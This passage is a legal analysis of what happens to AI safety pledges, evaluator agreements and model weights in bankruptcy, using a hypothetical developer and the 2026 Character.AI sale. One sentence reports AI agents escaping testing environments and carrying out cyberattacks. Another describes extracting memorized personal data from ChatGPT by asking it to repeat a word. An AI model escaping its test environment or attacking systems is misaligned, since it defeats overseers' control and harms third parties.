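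Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the ruling with a hypothetical photocopier lease. A dealer leases a copier to a law firm and promises to service it every month, then stops servicing it. The firm can return the copier, or keep it and sue over the missed service, but the dealer cannot take it back because of its own breach. Kagan reasoned that the result should be the same if the dealer goes bankrupt and rejects the lease, because section 365(g) provides that rejection "constitutes a breach." The only difference is that the firm will probably recover just a small fraction of its damages.

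The Court added that an estate has no greater rights than the debtor had, so rejection could not bring back a right that Tempnology had already given away. The Code lets trustees undo some earlier transfers, such as gifts made shortly before bankruptcy, but only under strict conditions. A debtor could evade those conditions if rejection also undid transfers.

Tempnology mainly argued that because Congress had expressly protected tenants, some licensees and certain other counterparties after rejection, everyone else must lose their rights. The Court drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of these protections. Congress had added them at different times over half a century, often to correct a court that had treated rejection as cancellation.

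This reasoning can bind a buyer as well as a debtor. In *Sunbeam Products, Inc. v. Chicago American Manufacturing, LLC* (2012), a company that had bought a bankrupt fan maker's patents and trademarks sued the manufacturer to which the debtor had outsourced production. The Seventh Circuit held that the trustee's rejection of the manufacturing contract had not ended the manufacturer's right to use the trademarks. In *Tempnology*, the Supreme Court adopted that reasoning. A buyer of Larkfield's weights therefore cannot assume that rejection ended every right Larkfield granted.

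But safety promises are mostly like the monthly service visits, because they concern what the developer will do in the future. If Larkfield had already licensed the evaluator to keep and study an older model, the evaluator could probably keep doing so after rejection. It could not make Larkfield hand over the next model, because Larkfield has yet to perform that part of the contract. Kagan wrote that through rejection a debtor "can escape all of its future contract obligations" and pay very little in return.

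*Tempnology* is more useful for the promises that don't depend on a contract. The Court wrote, citing section 959(b), that rejection does not exempt a debtor from the burdens that generally applicable law places on property owners. Larkfield could not use rejection to avoid its statutory duty to report incidents. It might call its settlement with the state an executory contract and try to reject it, but rejection would at most be a breach, and breaching a court order does not end the order.

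### Licensees can keep the model

Section 365(n) gives special protection to companies that license intellectual property from a debtor. Congress added it in 1988, after the Fourth Circuit's 1985 decision in *Lubrizol* allowed a debtor to revoke a patent license by rejecting it.

Suppose a hospital has a license to run a copy of Larkfield's main model on its own computers. If Larkfield rejects the license, the hospital can treat it as terminated and claim damages, or it can keep its rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy. If it keeps them, it must continue to pay all its royalties without deducting its losses, and Larkfield must not interfere with its use of the model. If the contract entitles the hospital to a copy it has not received, it can demand that copy.

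Section 365(n) applies only to intellectual property as the Code defines it. Baker Donelson thinks a license of weights protected as trade secrets would probably qualify, but a contract for access to a service might not. A customer that uses Larkfield's model over the internet has little to keep anyway, because it loses access when Larkfield turns off its servers. The firm also says section 365(n) rights generally survive a sale, so a buyer would have to let the hospital keep its copy.

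The section does not oblige Larkfield to keep the model safe. A licensee that keeps its rights can enforce any promise of exclusivity, but it cannot make the debtor perform the rest of the contract. If Larkfield had promised monthly safety updates, the hospital would lose them and still owe its full royalties, and it could end up running a model with a known fault that nobody was obliged to fix.

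It can also make a dangerous model harder to recall. If Larkfield had licensed its weights to a careless company, Larkfield's trustee could not get them back just by rejecting the license. The company would still have only the rights the license gave it, so a ban on removing the model's safety filters would remain in force. But enforcing the ban would be up to whoever took over Larkfield's side of the license, and a buyer that didn't care about the filters might not bother.

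Congress wrote section 365(n) to protect businesses that had paid for technology and built products around it. Members of the public, such as people who live near the hospital, may depend just as much on the model being safe, but the section does not protect them because they have no license to keep.

### What the evaluator would receive

Suppose the testing agreement has one year left. Larkfield was going to pay the evaluator $500,000, and the evaluator was going to spend $450,000 of that on staff and computing. Larkfield rejects the agreement before the evaluator starts work.

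Contract damages are meant to put the evaluator in the position it would have been in if Larkfield had performed. The evaluator has lost $500,000 in fees but saved $450,000 in costs, so its claim is for $50,000. Section 365(g) treats the breach as if it happened immediately before the bankruptcy filing, which makes the evaluator a general unsecured creditor, like Larkfield's landlords and cloud providers. It also has to file its claim on time, and Troutman Pepper (2023) warns that the deadline is often fairly short.

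Adding the evaluator's claim raises total unsecured claims from $400 million to $400.05 million, which barely changes what each creditor receives per dollar owed. The evaluator gets about $22,500 if the business sells for $500 million and about $15,000 if it sells for $440 million.

Rejection is therefore an easy business decision. Larkfield saves $500,000 and avoids a 30-day wait before each release, while its other creditors give up about $22,500. If the evaluator is a charity that tests models for free, it has no lost profit to claim, and rejection may save the charity money.

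This calculation leaves out the public's loss. Suppose the tests had a 1 percent chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 million of harm. Losing the tests would cost the public $1 million on average, which is 20 times the evaluator's claim. But the evaluator can claim only its own losses, and nobody else signed the agreement.

The evaluator could try to solve this by negotiating a fixed payment for any breach:

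| Terms of the testing agreement | Evaluator's claim | Payment if the business sells for $500 million | Payment if it sells for $440 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free testing | About $0 | About $0 | About $0 |
| Paid testing with a $50,000 profit | $50,000 | $22,500 | $15,000 |
| A fixed payment of $10 million for breach | $10 million | $4.4 million | $2.9 million |

*The figures leave out the costs of the case.*

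The fixed payment might not be enforceable, because courts refuse to enforce a sum that works as a penalty, and $10 million is 200 times the evaluator's actual loss. Even if a judge allowed it, the evaluator would receive more money but still have no right to test the next model. Larkfield's other unsecured creditors would bear the cost, receiving about 44 cents on the dollar instead of 45.

### When money cannot replace the promise

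The evaluator's best argument is that its right to test the model is not a claim. A bankruptcy discharge wipes out only debts, and the Code defines a debt as liability on a claim, so a right that is not a claim can survive. The evaluator would give up any payment for that right, because only creditors with claims get paid. Under section 101(5), the right to an injunction is a claim only if the same breach also "gives rise to a right to payment."

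The leading case is the Seventh Circuit's *Matter of Udell* (1994). Barry Udell worked for a carpet store in Fort Wayne, Indiana. His contract barred him from working in any similar business within 50 miles for three years after he left. If he did, the store could get both an injunction and $25,000 in damages. Udell left and soon bought a local carpet store. A state court ordered him to stop competing, and several days later he filed for Chapter 13 bankruptcy, which lets individuals repay debts over time.

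Udell argued that the injunction was a claim because the same breach also entitled his old employer to damages. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, holding that the right to an injunction is a claim only if payment is an alternative to it. The $25,000 in damages was an additional remedy, and under Indiana law the court could grant an injunction only if damages were inadequate. Bankruptcy therefore could not discharge Udell's duty to stop competing.

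Judge Joel Flaum agreed with the result but admitted that the court had departed from the plain text. He thought a literal reading would be absurd because it would let stalkers and polluters whose victims were also entitled to damages escape restraining orders by filing for bankruptcy.

Boshkoff's 1995 survey, *Bankruptcy in the Seventh Circuit*, argued that the court had misunderstood contract law. Udell's employer could have let him keep competing and sued for its future losses. It therefore had a choice between money and an injunction, which would make its right a claim even under the court's own test. The objection is strong because the injured side in almost any breach of contract can choose damages.

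The Sixth Circuit said in *Kennedy v. Medicap Pharmacies* (2001) that most courts had nevertheless reached the same result as *Udell* on promises not to compete. The debtors in *Kennedy* could obey the injunction at no cost by no longer breaking their promise. The Sixth Circuit had earlier allowed bankruptcy to discharge an order that required a man to restore land he had mined for coal.

Some promises can remain enforceable after a debtor rejects the contract that contains them. In 2024, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, a Michigan bankruptcy judge let an auto repair shop reject its franchise agreement but held that the shop's promises not to compete and to keep information confidential remained enforceable. The judge reasoned that a payment for lost royalties would not protect the franchisor's trademarks, confidential information or customer goodwill.

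Some courts have disagreed. In *Maids International, Inc. v. Ward (In Re Ward)* (1996), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Massachusetts treated a cleaning franchisor's right to an injunction as a claim because the franchisor could have chosen damages, much as Boshkoff had argued. An Illinois bankruptcy court, which has to follow *Udell*, also treated a heating franchisor's right as a claim in 2019, according to Lathrop GPM's *Bankruptcy Court Concludes That a Franchisor's Right to Injunctive Relief*. The contract and state law can therefore change the result.

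Much would depend on the wording of Larkfield's testing agreement. A promise not to release a model until the evaluator has had it for 30 days looks like the promises in *Udell* and *Kennedy*, because Larkfield can keep it by waiting. A promise to pay for tests looks more like a debt. The evaluator would also have to convince a judge that damages are inadequate, and could argue that $50,000 cannot replace a test for dangerous capabilities. Larkfield would reply that an injunction is supposed to prevent harm to the party requesting it, and that the evaluator itself would suffer little.

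The evaluator would also need the bankruptcy judge to lift the automatic stay before it could enforce its right in another court, because it lacks the state's police power. In *Udell*, the Seventh Circuit sent the case back on the stay question so that the lower court could weigh the prejudice to the estate, the hardship to each side and the employer's chance of winning. Boshkoff thought this made no sense, because bankruptcy cannot discharge a right that is not a claim.

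### Why the buyer may still be free

*Udell*, *Kennedy* and the Michigan case all involved debtors that had made the promises themselves. None of the courts had to decide whether those promises would bind a stranger who bought the debtor's business. If Udell had sold his carpet store, the buyer could have competed with Udell's old employer, because the buyer had never promised not to.

Larkfield's evaluator has the same problem. If Larkfield sells everything and liquidates, the evaluator's right survives only against a company that will never release another model. The argument is much more useful if Larkfield reorganizes under new owners, because the evaluator could then ask a court to stop the same company from releasing its next model without a test.

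The evaluator needs another legal basis to enforce its right to test against a buyer. The buyer might take over the testing agreement by assignment, but only if it chooses to. A court might treat the buyer as Larkfield's successor, although a free-and-clear sale order is normally written to prevent that. Or a court might hold that the right to test attaches to the weights.

Land law provides some support for the last idea. In *Gouveia v. Tazbir*, another Seventh Circuit case from 1994, the court refused to let a debtor reject a recorded covenant that restricted how several neighboring owners could use their land, partly because the covenant was not an executory contract. A buyer of such land can find the covenant in the public records. Weights have no comparable registry, so a buyer might learn about the testing agreement only if Larkfield disclosed it.

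The evaluator's one argument against the sale order is that a court cannot easily make it accept money under the fifth condition for a free-and-clear sale if money cannot replace its right to test. The buyer could still rely on one of the other four conditions, such as consent if the evaluator did not object in time. Even if the right survived the sale order, the evaluator would have to show why a right against Larkfield binds anyone else.

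### The ruling that would settle it

A Third Circuit decision could settle this for companies that file in Delaware. In the ideal case, a developer has promised an evaluator 30 days with each new model before release. The developer rejects the agreement, and a buyer that knew about the promise takes the weights free and clear, over the evaluator's timely objection to the sale. When the buyer prepares to release an improved version without a test, the evaluator asks for an injunction against the buyer.

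The court would have to decide whether the evaluator's right was a claim and whether it attached to the weights. If the evaluator won only on the first point, it would have a right against a company with no assets left. If it won on both, developers could write safety promises that bind whoever buys the model in a bankruptcy sale.

That decision would not settle the status of a public pledge, because no evaluator or other counterparty signed it. Contract law is mainly state law, so a state's highest court would have to rule that a developer owes a duty to people who rely on its published framework. It would also have to explain how anyone can rely on a document that the developer is free to change.

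The evaluator may never bring the first case. An appeal could easily cost more than the $22,500 the evaluator stands to collect, and most of the benefit of winning would go to the public. A foundation might pay for the appeal, or a state attorney general might support it, but the evaluator would have to find that help before the sale closed.

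## Whether customer-data law reaches safety pledges or the model itself

Regulators restricted the sale of Toysmart's customer list even though its customers had never signed its privacy policy. Supporters of the conditional-sale view would like judges to treat safety pledges the same way, including Larkfield's safety framework, which nobody signed. They could argue that selling the weights would deceive people who believed the pledge, or that the weights contain personal data and so the law on customers' information applies to the model itself. Either argument might succeed in a particular case, but neither depends on how dangerous the model is.

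### What people gave in return for the promise

A company can usually name the people to whom it promised privacy, because their names are in the records it wants to sell. Toysmart's customers gave it details about their families while it was promising to keep those details private, so Commissioner Thompson could call the promise the basis for the list's existence. Larkfield, by contrast, did not get its weights in return for a safety pledge. Some customers and employees may have chosen Larkfield because of the pledge, but it would have needed the same data and computing power to train the model without one.

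The harm also falls on different people. A company that breaks a privacy promise mostly hurts the customers who received it. If Larkfield's buyer releases a dangerous model, the victims could be people who have never heard of Larkfield.

| | Privacy promise | Public safety pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the company promised | Customers in its records | The public at large |
| Who relied on the promise | Customers who handed over information | Perhaps some customers, employees and investors |
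| Who can sue if the company breaks it | The FTC, state attorneys general and sometimes customers | The FTC or a state, if the pledge misled consumers; otherwise usually nobody |
| Bankruptcy Code provisions that address it | Sections 332 and 363(b)(1) | None |

The Code's definition of personally identifiable information, in section 101, also covers birth dates and any other information that would lead to a person being contacted or identified, but only in connection with basic details such as a name or email address. The definition doesn't cover a model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent, because that ability is not information about an individual.

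Section 332 leaves slightly more room. The ombudsman's report may cover "potential costs or benefits to consumers," which FindLaw's *11 U.S.C. § 332* lists separately from losses or gains of privacy. If Larkfield sold its customer records along with the weights, an ombudsman could arguably tell the judge that the buyer planned to remove the model's safety filters. But the report is supposed to help the judge assess only the sale of personal data. A buyer that wanted only the weights could leave the customer records out of the deal, and then there might be no ombudsman.

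### Whether the sale would deceive anyone

The FTC can sue over a broken promise without proving that the promise was a contract, as it did with Toysmart. Under the test restated in FTC (2016), a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions about a product.

Toysmart fitted this test well because it tried to do exactly what it had promised not to do. Larkfield's framework is about deploying models, and selling weights does not deploy them. The buyer may later release the model without the safeguards, but it never promised to use them. The FTC would have a much better case if Larkfield had also promised never to transfer its weights to a company that had not adopted the same safeguards, because selling to such a company would then break the promise.

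Even if the FTC had a case, Larkfield could fix the deception simply by emailing its customers before the closing that the buyer would not follow the framework. Customers who cared could leave, and the rest would no longer be misled. Toysmart could not solve its problem that way, because it already had the children's names and birthdates. Larkfield's email would not help people who were never its customers but would be at risk from an unsafe release.

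The FTC's 2016 statement covers only commercial speech, so Larkfield might also argue that the statement doesn't apply to its framework, which is a policy document rather than advertising. That argument would be weaker if Larkfield's sales staff had quoted the framework to hospitals.

The FTC is already examining solvent developers. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On October 14, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 26, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives,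 as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

Brinsa (2026), a consultant, argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence under consumer-protection law. That seems plausible, and a case against a solvent developer would show how the FTC reads such statements. But deception is an awkward theory for the incidents behind the investigation. CBS News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed cases of their AI agents escaping testing environments and carrying out cyberattacks. The victims of such an attack may never have read a safety pledge, so it is hard to say that a pledge deceived them.

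The FTC Act also prohibits unfair practices, and Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the investigation covers these too. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Unfairness fits a reckless release better than deception does, and it requires no promise. The FTC would then sue the buyer over the buyer's own conduct, as the public-law view recommends, and Larkfield's old pledge would at most be evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

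### Personal data inside the weights

A model can memorize parts of its training documents, even though it does not store them as files. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together European privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. The board relied on studies including *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), in which researchers got ChatGPT to output memorized text, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

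The research does not show that every model contains everyone's data. The EDPB also cited a 2024 paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. These attacks try to infer from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a particular record, but nobody can easily check how often they would wrongly flag a model that wasn't. Getting the model to reproduce the record provides much better evidence.

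The board therefore wants regulators to decide case by case. It treats a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from the weights, or obtain it by asking the model questions, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. Regulators should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could do. This matters in a sale because the buyer would get the weights and could switch off any filter Larkfield had used to block personal data in the model's answers.

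If a model is not anonymous, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply to a buyer that runs it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects the buyer to check whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a violation. A regulator can order the developer to erase the unlawful data or, if that is not possible, the whole model. It should first consider whether a lesser measure, such as retraining, would work, and weigh the risk to the people in the data against the cost.

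European regulators might be able to act while Larkfield was still in bankruptcy. The Code's definition of a "governmental unit" includes foreign states and their agencies, so as worded, the police-power exception to the automatic stay covers the Irish data protection authority as well as an American attorney general. However, an Irish order could be hard to enforce against servers in Virginia.

These rules concern privacy. The board's position is that the GDPR would not apply to running the model if Larkfield could show that it no longer contained personal data, even if Larkfield had trained it unlawfully. Removing personal data would not necessarily remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen.

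Memorized data fits less well with the American rules for bankruptcy sales, which cover only information that people gave the debtor to get something for personal or household use. Most of what Larkfield's main model memorized probably came from public web pages rather than from people who gave Larkfield their information. But suppose patients typed their names and symptoms into Larkfield's medical assistant, Larkfield trained it further on those conversations, and a tester could make it repeat them. A state could then argue that selling the assistant's weights was a sale of patients' information, and ask for an ombudsman if Larkfield had promised not to transfer that information.

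A judge would have almost no precedent for deciding whether customer-data law covers safety pledges or the model itself. The states' request to keep certain Character.AI models out of its sale reflects the worry that models might retain customer data. Jones points out that deleting children's private chats would not prove that the models no longer contained them.

### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC has gone further than restricting a sale, requiring companies in two settlements to destroy models they had built with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy a model deletion order or algorithmic disgorgement.

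The first involved Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but turned it on automatically. Only users in the European Union and three U.S. states could turn it off. The company also allegedly kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. The commissioners voted 4–0 in 2021 to finalize the settlement.

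Everalbum's settlement with the FTC required it to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought it was the first FTC settlement to require deletion of intellectual property as well as data. The legal basis was section 5(a) of the FTC Act, the general ban on deceptive and unfair practices. According to the World Privacy Forum, Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to forfeit the "fruits of its deception." JOLT Digest reported that he contrasted the case with settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion but both kept their algorithms.

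The second settlement, in 2022, was with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that they collected children's personal information without telling parents or getting their consent, and kept it longer than they reasonably needed to. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models or algorithms built even partly with that information. This time the FTC relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act as well as section 5, according to Willkie. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* explains that deletion stops a company from profiting further from the data, which a fine does not do.

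Both orders identified the models by the data that went into them. Kurbo's models had to be deleted because the companies should not have had the children's information, although nobody suggested that the models could hurt the public. Such an order would not cover a model that Larkfield trained entirely on lawful data, even if the model could design a nerve agent. Deletion takes back something the company gained by breaking the law, and a dangerous capability is not an unlawful gain if no law forbids having it.

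A deletion order could still help with safety indirectly, because the words "in whole or in part" are broad. Suppose Larkfield had trained its main model partly on children's chats collected without parental consent. If the first bidder thought there was a 12 percent chance of losing the entire $500 million model, it would cut its offer by $60 million, to $440 million. The FTC might then agree not to seek deletion if the second bidder bought the model and kept its safety promises. The second bidder could keep its offer at $440 million, equal to the first bidder's, so the suppliers would lose nothing by accepting it. But the FTC would be using a privacy violation to obtain safety terms, and it would have no such leverage over a developer that had collected its data lawfully.

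Both precedents were settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that fought it. Both also involved the companies that had collected the data. If Larkfield sold the model before the FTC acted, the buyer would argue that it had deceived nobody, so the FTC would do better to get its order before the sale. The FTC could probably enforce the order despite the automatic stay, because it would require deletion rather than payment. Deleting the model would destroy the lender's collateral.

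### What Congress wrote for failing hospitals

The 2005 law that created the privacy ombudsman also created one for patients. Under section 333, when a health care business files for bankruptcy, the judge must order the appointment of a patient care ombudsman within 30 days unless the patients do not need one. The ombudsman monitors the quality of care and represents the patients, who may not be creditors. As Justice Department lawyers DeAngelis and Bridenhagen (2008) explain in *The United States Trustee Program Administers BAPCPA's Patient Care Ombudsman Requirements*, the ombudsman interviews patients and staff and reports at least every 60 days, but must alert the judge immediately if care is getting significantly worse.

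Judges use the provision selectively. By the end of 2007, they had ordered an ombudsman in 33 of the 47 nursing home cases and 16 of the 33 hospital cases the program had identified. Most of the hospitals without one had already closed or changed hands. Among other health care businesses, such as doctors' practices, the rate was below 10 percent. One Florida judge considered the cost to the estate, but the program argued that cost should not determine the decision and that a budget could limit it. Its lawyers found that the costs had generally not been significant.

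Section 351 applies when a health care business cannot afford to store patient records as the law requires. According to ABI's *New Rules Concerning Patient Record Disposal*, the business must publish a newspaper notice and try to contact patients directly. Under the rule in OpenJurist's *11 USC Appendix Rule 6011*, the notice must say how to claim records and when the trustee will destroy unclaimed ones, but it cannot identify any patient. Patients and insurers have a year to claim the records. The trustee then asks the relevant federal agencies to take what is left and, if they refuse, destroys it. When destroying electronic records, the trustee must make sure that nobody can retrieve them.

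Selling a medical assistant would not by itself bring Larkfield under either section. A health care business must be primarily engaged in offering diagnosis and treatment to the public, and some courts have limited the term to institutions such as hospitals and nursing homes. But the two sections show that Congress can require a bankruptcy court to protect people who are owed no money, and require a trustee to destroy part of the estate.

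A bankruptcy rule written for one kind of record can fail in practice. Farrell Fritz's *Is the Bankruptcy Code Provision on Disposal of Patient Records Useless?* finds that businesses seem to rarely use section 351, which covers the disposal of patient records, because following the procedure probably costs more than storing the records.

### What a rule for model weights would have to specify

Congress would first have to choose what triggers the rule. A rule triggered by safety pledges, as section 363(b)(1) is triggered by privacy policies, would favor developers that never made any and encourage a failing developer to withdraw its pledge just before filing for bankruptcy. Section 333 is a better template because it depends on the type of business and presumes that patients need protection.

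The rule would also need a definition of a dangerous model. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but it would miss later models that reach the same abilities with less. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but a developer that has just laid off its safety staff may not be able to run them.

An ombudsman for weights would need technical skill, access to the developer's internal test results and a duty to keep those results secret. The 30 days that section 333 allows would be too long, given that General Motors completed its sale in 40 days. The cost should be manageable. If the ombudsman and a team of testers cost Larkfield's estate $1 million, its suppliers would lose a quarter of a cent on each dollar owed, compared with 15 cents if the judge accepted the safer bid.

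Somebody must then decide who can buy the model. Congress could leave this to the judge, but the 2005 test would be a poor guide because it lets a sale proceed unless an objector shows that it would break other law. A stricter rule would make the buyer prove that it can secure the weights and maintain specified safeguards. It would be simpler for a federal agency to approve bidders before the auction, so that every bid included the cost of complying. The agency could also check on the buyer after the sale, when the bankruptcy judge and the ombudsman would no longer be involved.

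To avoid the gap that 23andMe used, the rule would have to cover every way of transferring control, including sales of subsidiaries, credit bids by lenders, licenses to copy the model and Chapter 11 plans that give the company new owners.

The hardest choice is what to do if no approved buyer comes forward. A rule modeled on section 351 would have the estate offer the weights to a federal agency, then delete every copy it controls. But patient records are an expense for a failing hospital, whereas the weights may be Larkfield's only valuable asset. Deleting them could wipe out the lender's $300 million, and the lender would probably argue that the government had taken its property without compensation. Congress could pay the lender, or apply the rule only to loans made after it passed, in which case lenders would know the risk in advance and charge developers more.

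## The Character.AI sale of 2026

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Congress had written no rule for model weights by then. The company's sale is the most direct evidence yet of what happens to an AI company's safety measures in bankruptcy. The buyer would get the company's AI models, and state attorneys general warned from the start that it could drop the company's limit on how children use them. The company has since left children's accounts out of the sale, but the contract the buyer signed in November did not require it to keep the limit.

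Character.AI is a companion-chatbot company that lets people create AI characters and talk to them. It does not develop the most capable models, so the case cannot show how a court would treat a pledge about weapons or cyberattacks. The states may also fight harder here than they would for Larkfield's public pledge, because they can point to millions of children's accounts and to laws that protect children and personal data. The case also does not test how the federal government might get involved in the sale of a much more capable model.

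### Disney's license and the rest of the company

Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Several states had begun investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. His mother alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Jones noted that the parties settled the case in October 2026.

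According to the court notice in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company set out to sell or license substantially all of its assets free and clear. A Disney subsidiary signed the first deal on October 13, offering $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive license to some of its intellectual property. The license excluded the app, the brand and users' data. Because it was non-exclusive, Character.AI could still sell the same technology to someone else.

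Public descriptions of the license do not make clear whether Disney would receive copies of any model weights. If it did, two companies would hold the weights after the sale, and safety terms that bound only the platform's buyer would not restrict Disney. The states objected to both the license and the later platform sale.

It was also unclear at first whether the platform itself was for sale. On October 29, the states complained that the company's sale motion did not make this "readily apparent," as Rijo (2026) reported in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*. The platform would shut down if nobody wanted to keep running it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary of press reports and court filings.

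### A limit that a buyer could reverse

In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called this step extraordinary and in many respects "more conservative than our peers." In 2026 the company outlined further measures, including help for users who express suicidal thoughts and closer monitoring of conversations.

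Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice about any future sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes them as writing that the limit on minors' chats "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser." The Illinois Attorney General's release, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), likewise describes the company's measures as "not compulsory."

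The states thus accepted the main premise of the clean-title view. They treated the limit as a company policy that the next owner could change, and asked for terms that would prevent that. They did not argue that the limit attached to the models or that users could enforce it against a buyer.

They also thought the limit was too weak even under Character.AI. It applied only to users the company correctly identified as minors, it did not cover a feature called Stories, and users could get around it. A buyer could therefore keep the policy unchanged and still leave many children in open-ended chats.

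A new owner might have a financial reason to loosen the safeguards for teenagers. The states cited company records showing more than 21.6 million U.S. accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million, or about 10 percent, had a declared age under 18. A buyer taking over a business that loses $8 million a month has to raise revenue or cut costs. Letting teenagers chat freely again might raise revenue, and spending less on monitoring would cut costs.

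The states had tried to settle these issues with the company before the bankruptcy but "could not reach agreement" in time. Only Kentucky had sued. If the two sides had agreed and a judge had entered the terms as an order, the states would have had something like Larkfield's settlement and could have tried to extend it to the buyer. Instead, they had to ask for each protection as a condition of the sale.

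Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, counted nine conditions in the notice. In Bot Mutiny's summary, the states wanted a buyer to accept:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user enters
- restrictions on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
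- a privacy program
- advertising opt-outs that work across a user's devices
- a ban on training models with chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before any sale
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

Most of these would require the buyer to keep doing something for years, so somebody would have to monitor the buyer and be able to sue. The chance to delete data is easier to enforce because the company could provide it before the sale closed, while the judge was still supervising the case.

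### The dispute over an ombudsman

On October 27 the U.S. Trustee asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The Trustee called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on July 1, while already looking for a buyer (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The Trustee wanted the company to show what earlier versions had allowed and how it had told users about changes. Two days later, the 39 states and the District of Columbia adopted the Trustee's objection in full.

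Character.AI replied that its policy on the filing date allowed it to transfer user data in a sale, so the Code did not require an ombudsman. It added that it lacked the cash for a much longer process but was willing to consent to an ombudsman's appointment in appropriate circumstances.

The July update may not have mattered much, although it looks like the kind of last-minute change Judge Bradley warned about. A version of the policy from August 2025 already let the company disclose "certain information" when it sold its assets. If the July version merely kept that clause, the company did not need to loosen its policy before filing.

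The chatbots may have given users a very different impression. When a user asked whether conversations would stay private, one chatbot's reply began "Not without your explicit permission," according to the U.S. Trustee's filing. Under Judge Walsh's reading of the Code in the 23andMe case, only the formal policy counts, so a reply like this would not trigger the 2005 test. Judge Brendan Shannon, who is handling this case and also approved the RadioShack agreement, does not have to follow that reading. Even if he does, the reply could help a state argue that the company deceived its users.

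At a hearing on October 30, Shannon did not require an ombudsman but strongly encouraged the company to consider one. He also indicated that he would overrule objections to the sale procedures, which he approved on November 4. The U.S. Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman on November 18, and *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) announced the appointment for Oregon's attorney general the same day. Thomson was appointed 19 days before the sale hearing, and the Code requires at least seven.

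Pennsylvania's attorney general said her role covers sales that involve "AI-related assets and platform operations" as well as user accounts and chats. That seems to give her some room to discuss how a buyer would run the models. But Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reported that North Carolina's attorney general described her job as advising on the "consumer privacy implications" of a sale. She could readily object to a buyer that trained new models on old chats. She would have a weaker basis for objecting to one that let children back into open-ended conversations, unless she could show that this also affected their privacy.

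### A contract without the states' conditions

On November 5 the company filed a 48-page form for buyers of everything outside Disney's license. The form left the price and the list of assets blank and offered the assets "as is." It contained none of the states' nine conditions, so a bidder that wanted to accept them would have had to add them.

Sale contracts often let a buyer withdraw if the business suffers a "material adverse effect" before the closing. The form excluded objections and investigations by state attorneys general from that definition, so a buyer that signed on these terms could not easily withdraw over the states' opposition. This made it harder for the states to stop a sale by scaring off the buyer.

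Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC became a Delaware company on November 13. The next day, Character.AI named it the stalking-horse bidder for the platform. It offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bid covered the AI models, the app and Character.AI's advertising accounts. If Character.AI sold to someone else, Smirks and Pangs would receive a breakup fee of $350,000, or 3.5 percent of its cash offer.

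The two sides signed a 60-page contract on November 16. Objections to its terms were due by 9 p.m. on November 18. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, compared the signed contract with the form and found new statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general.

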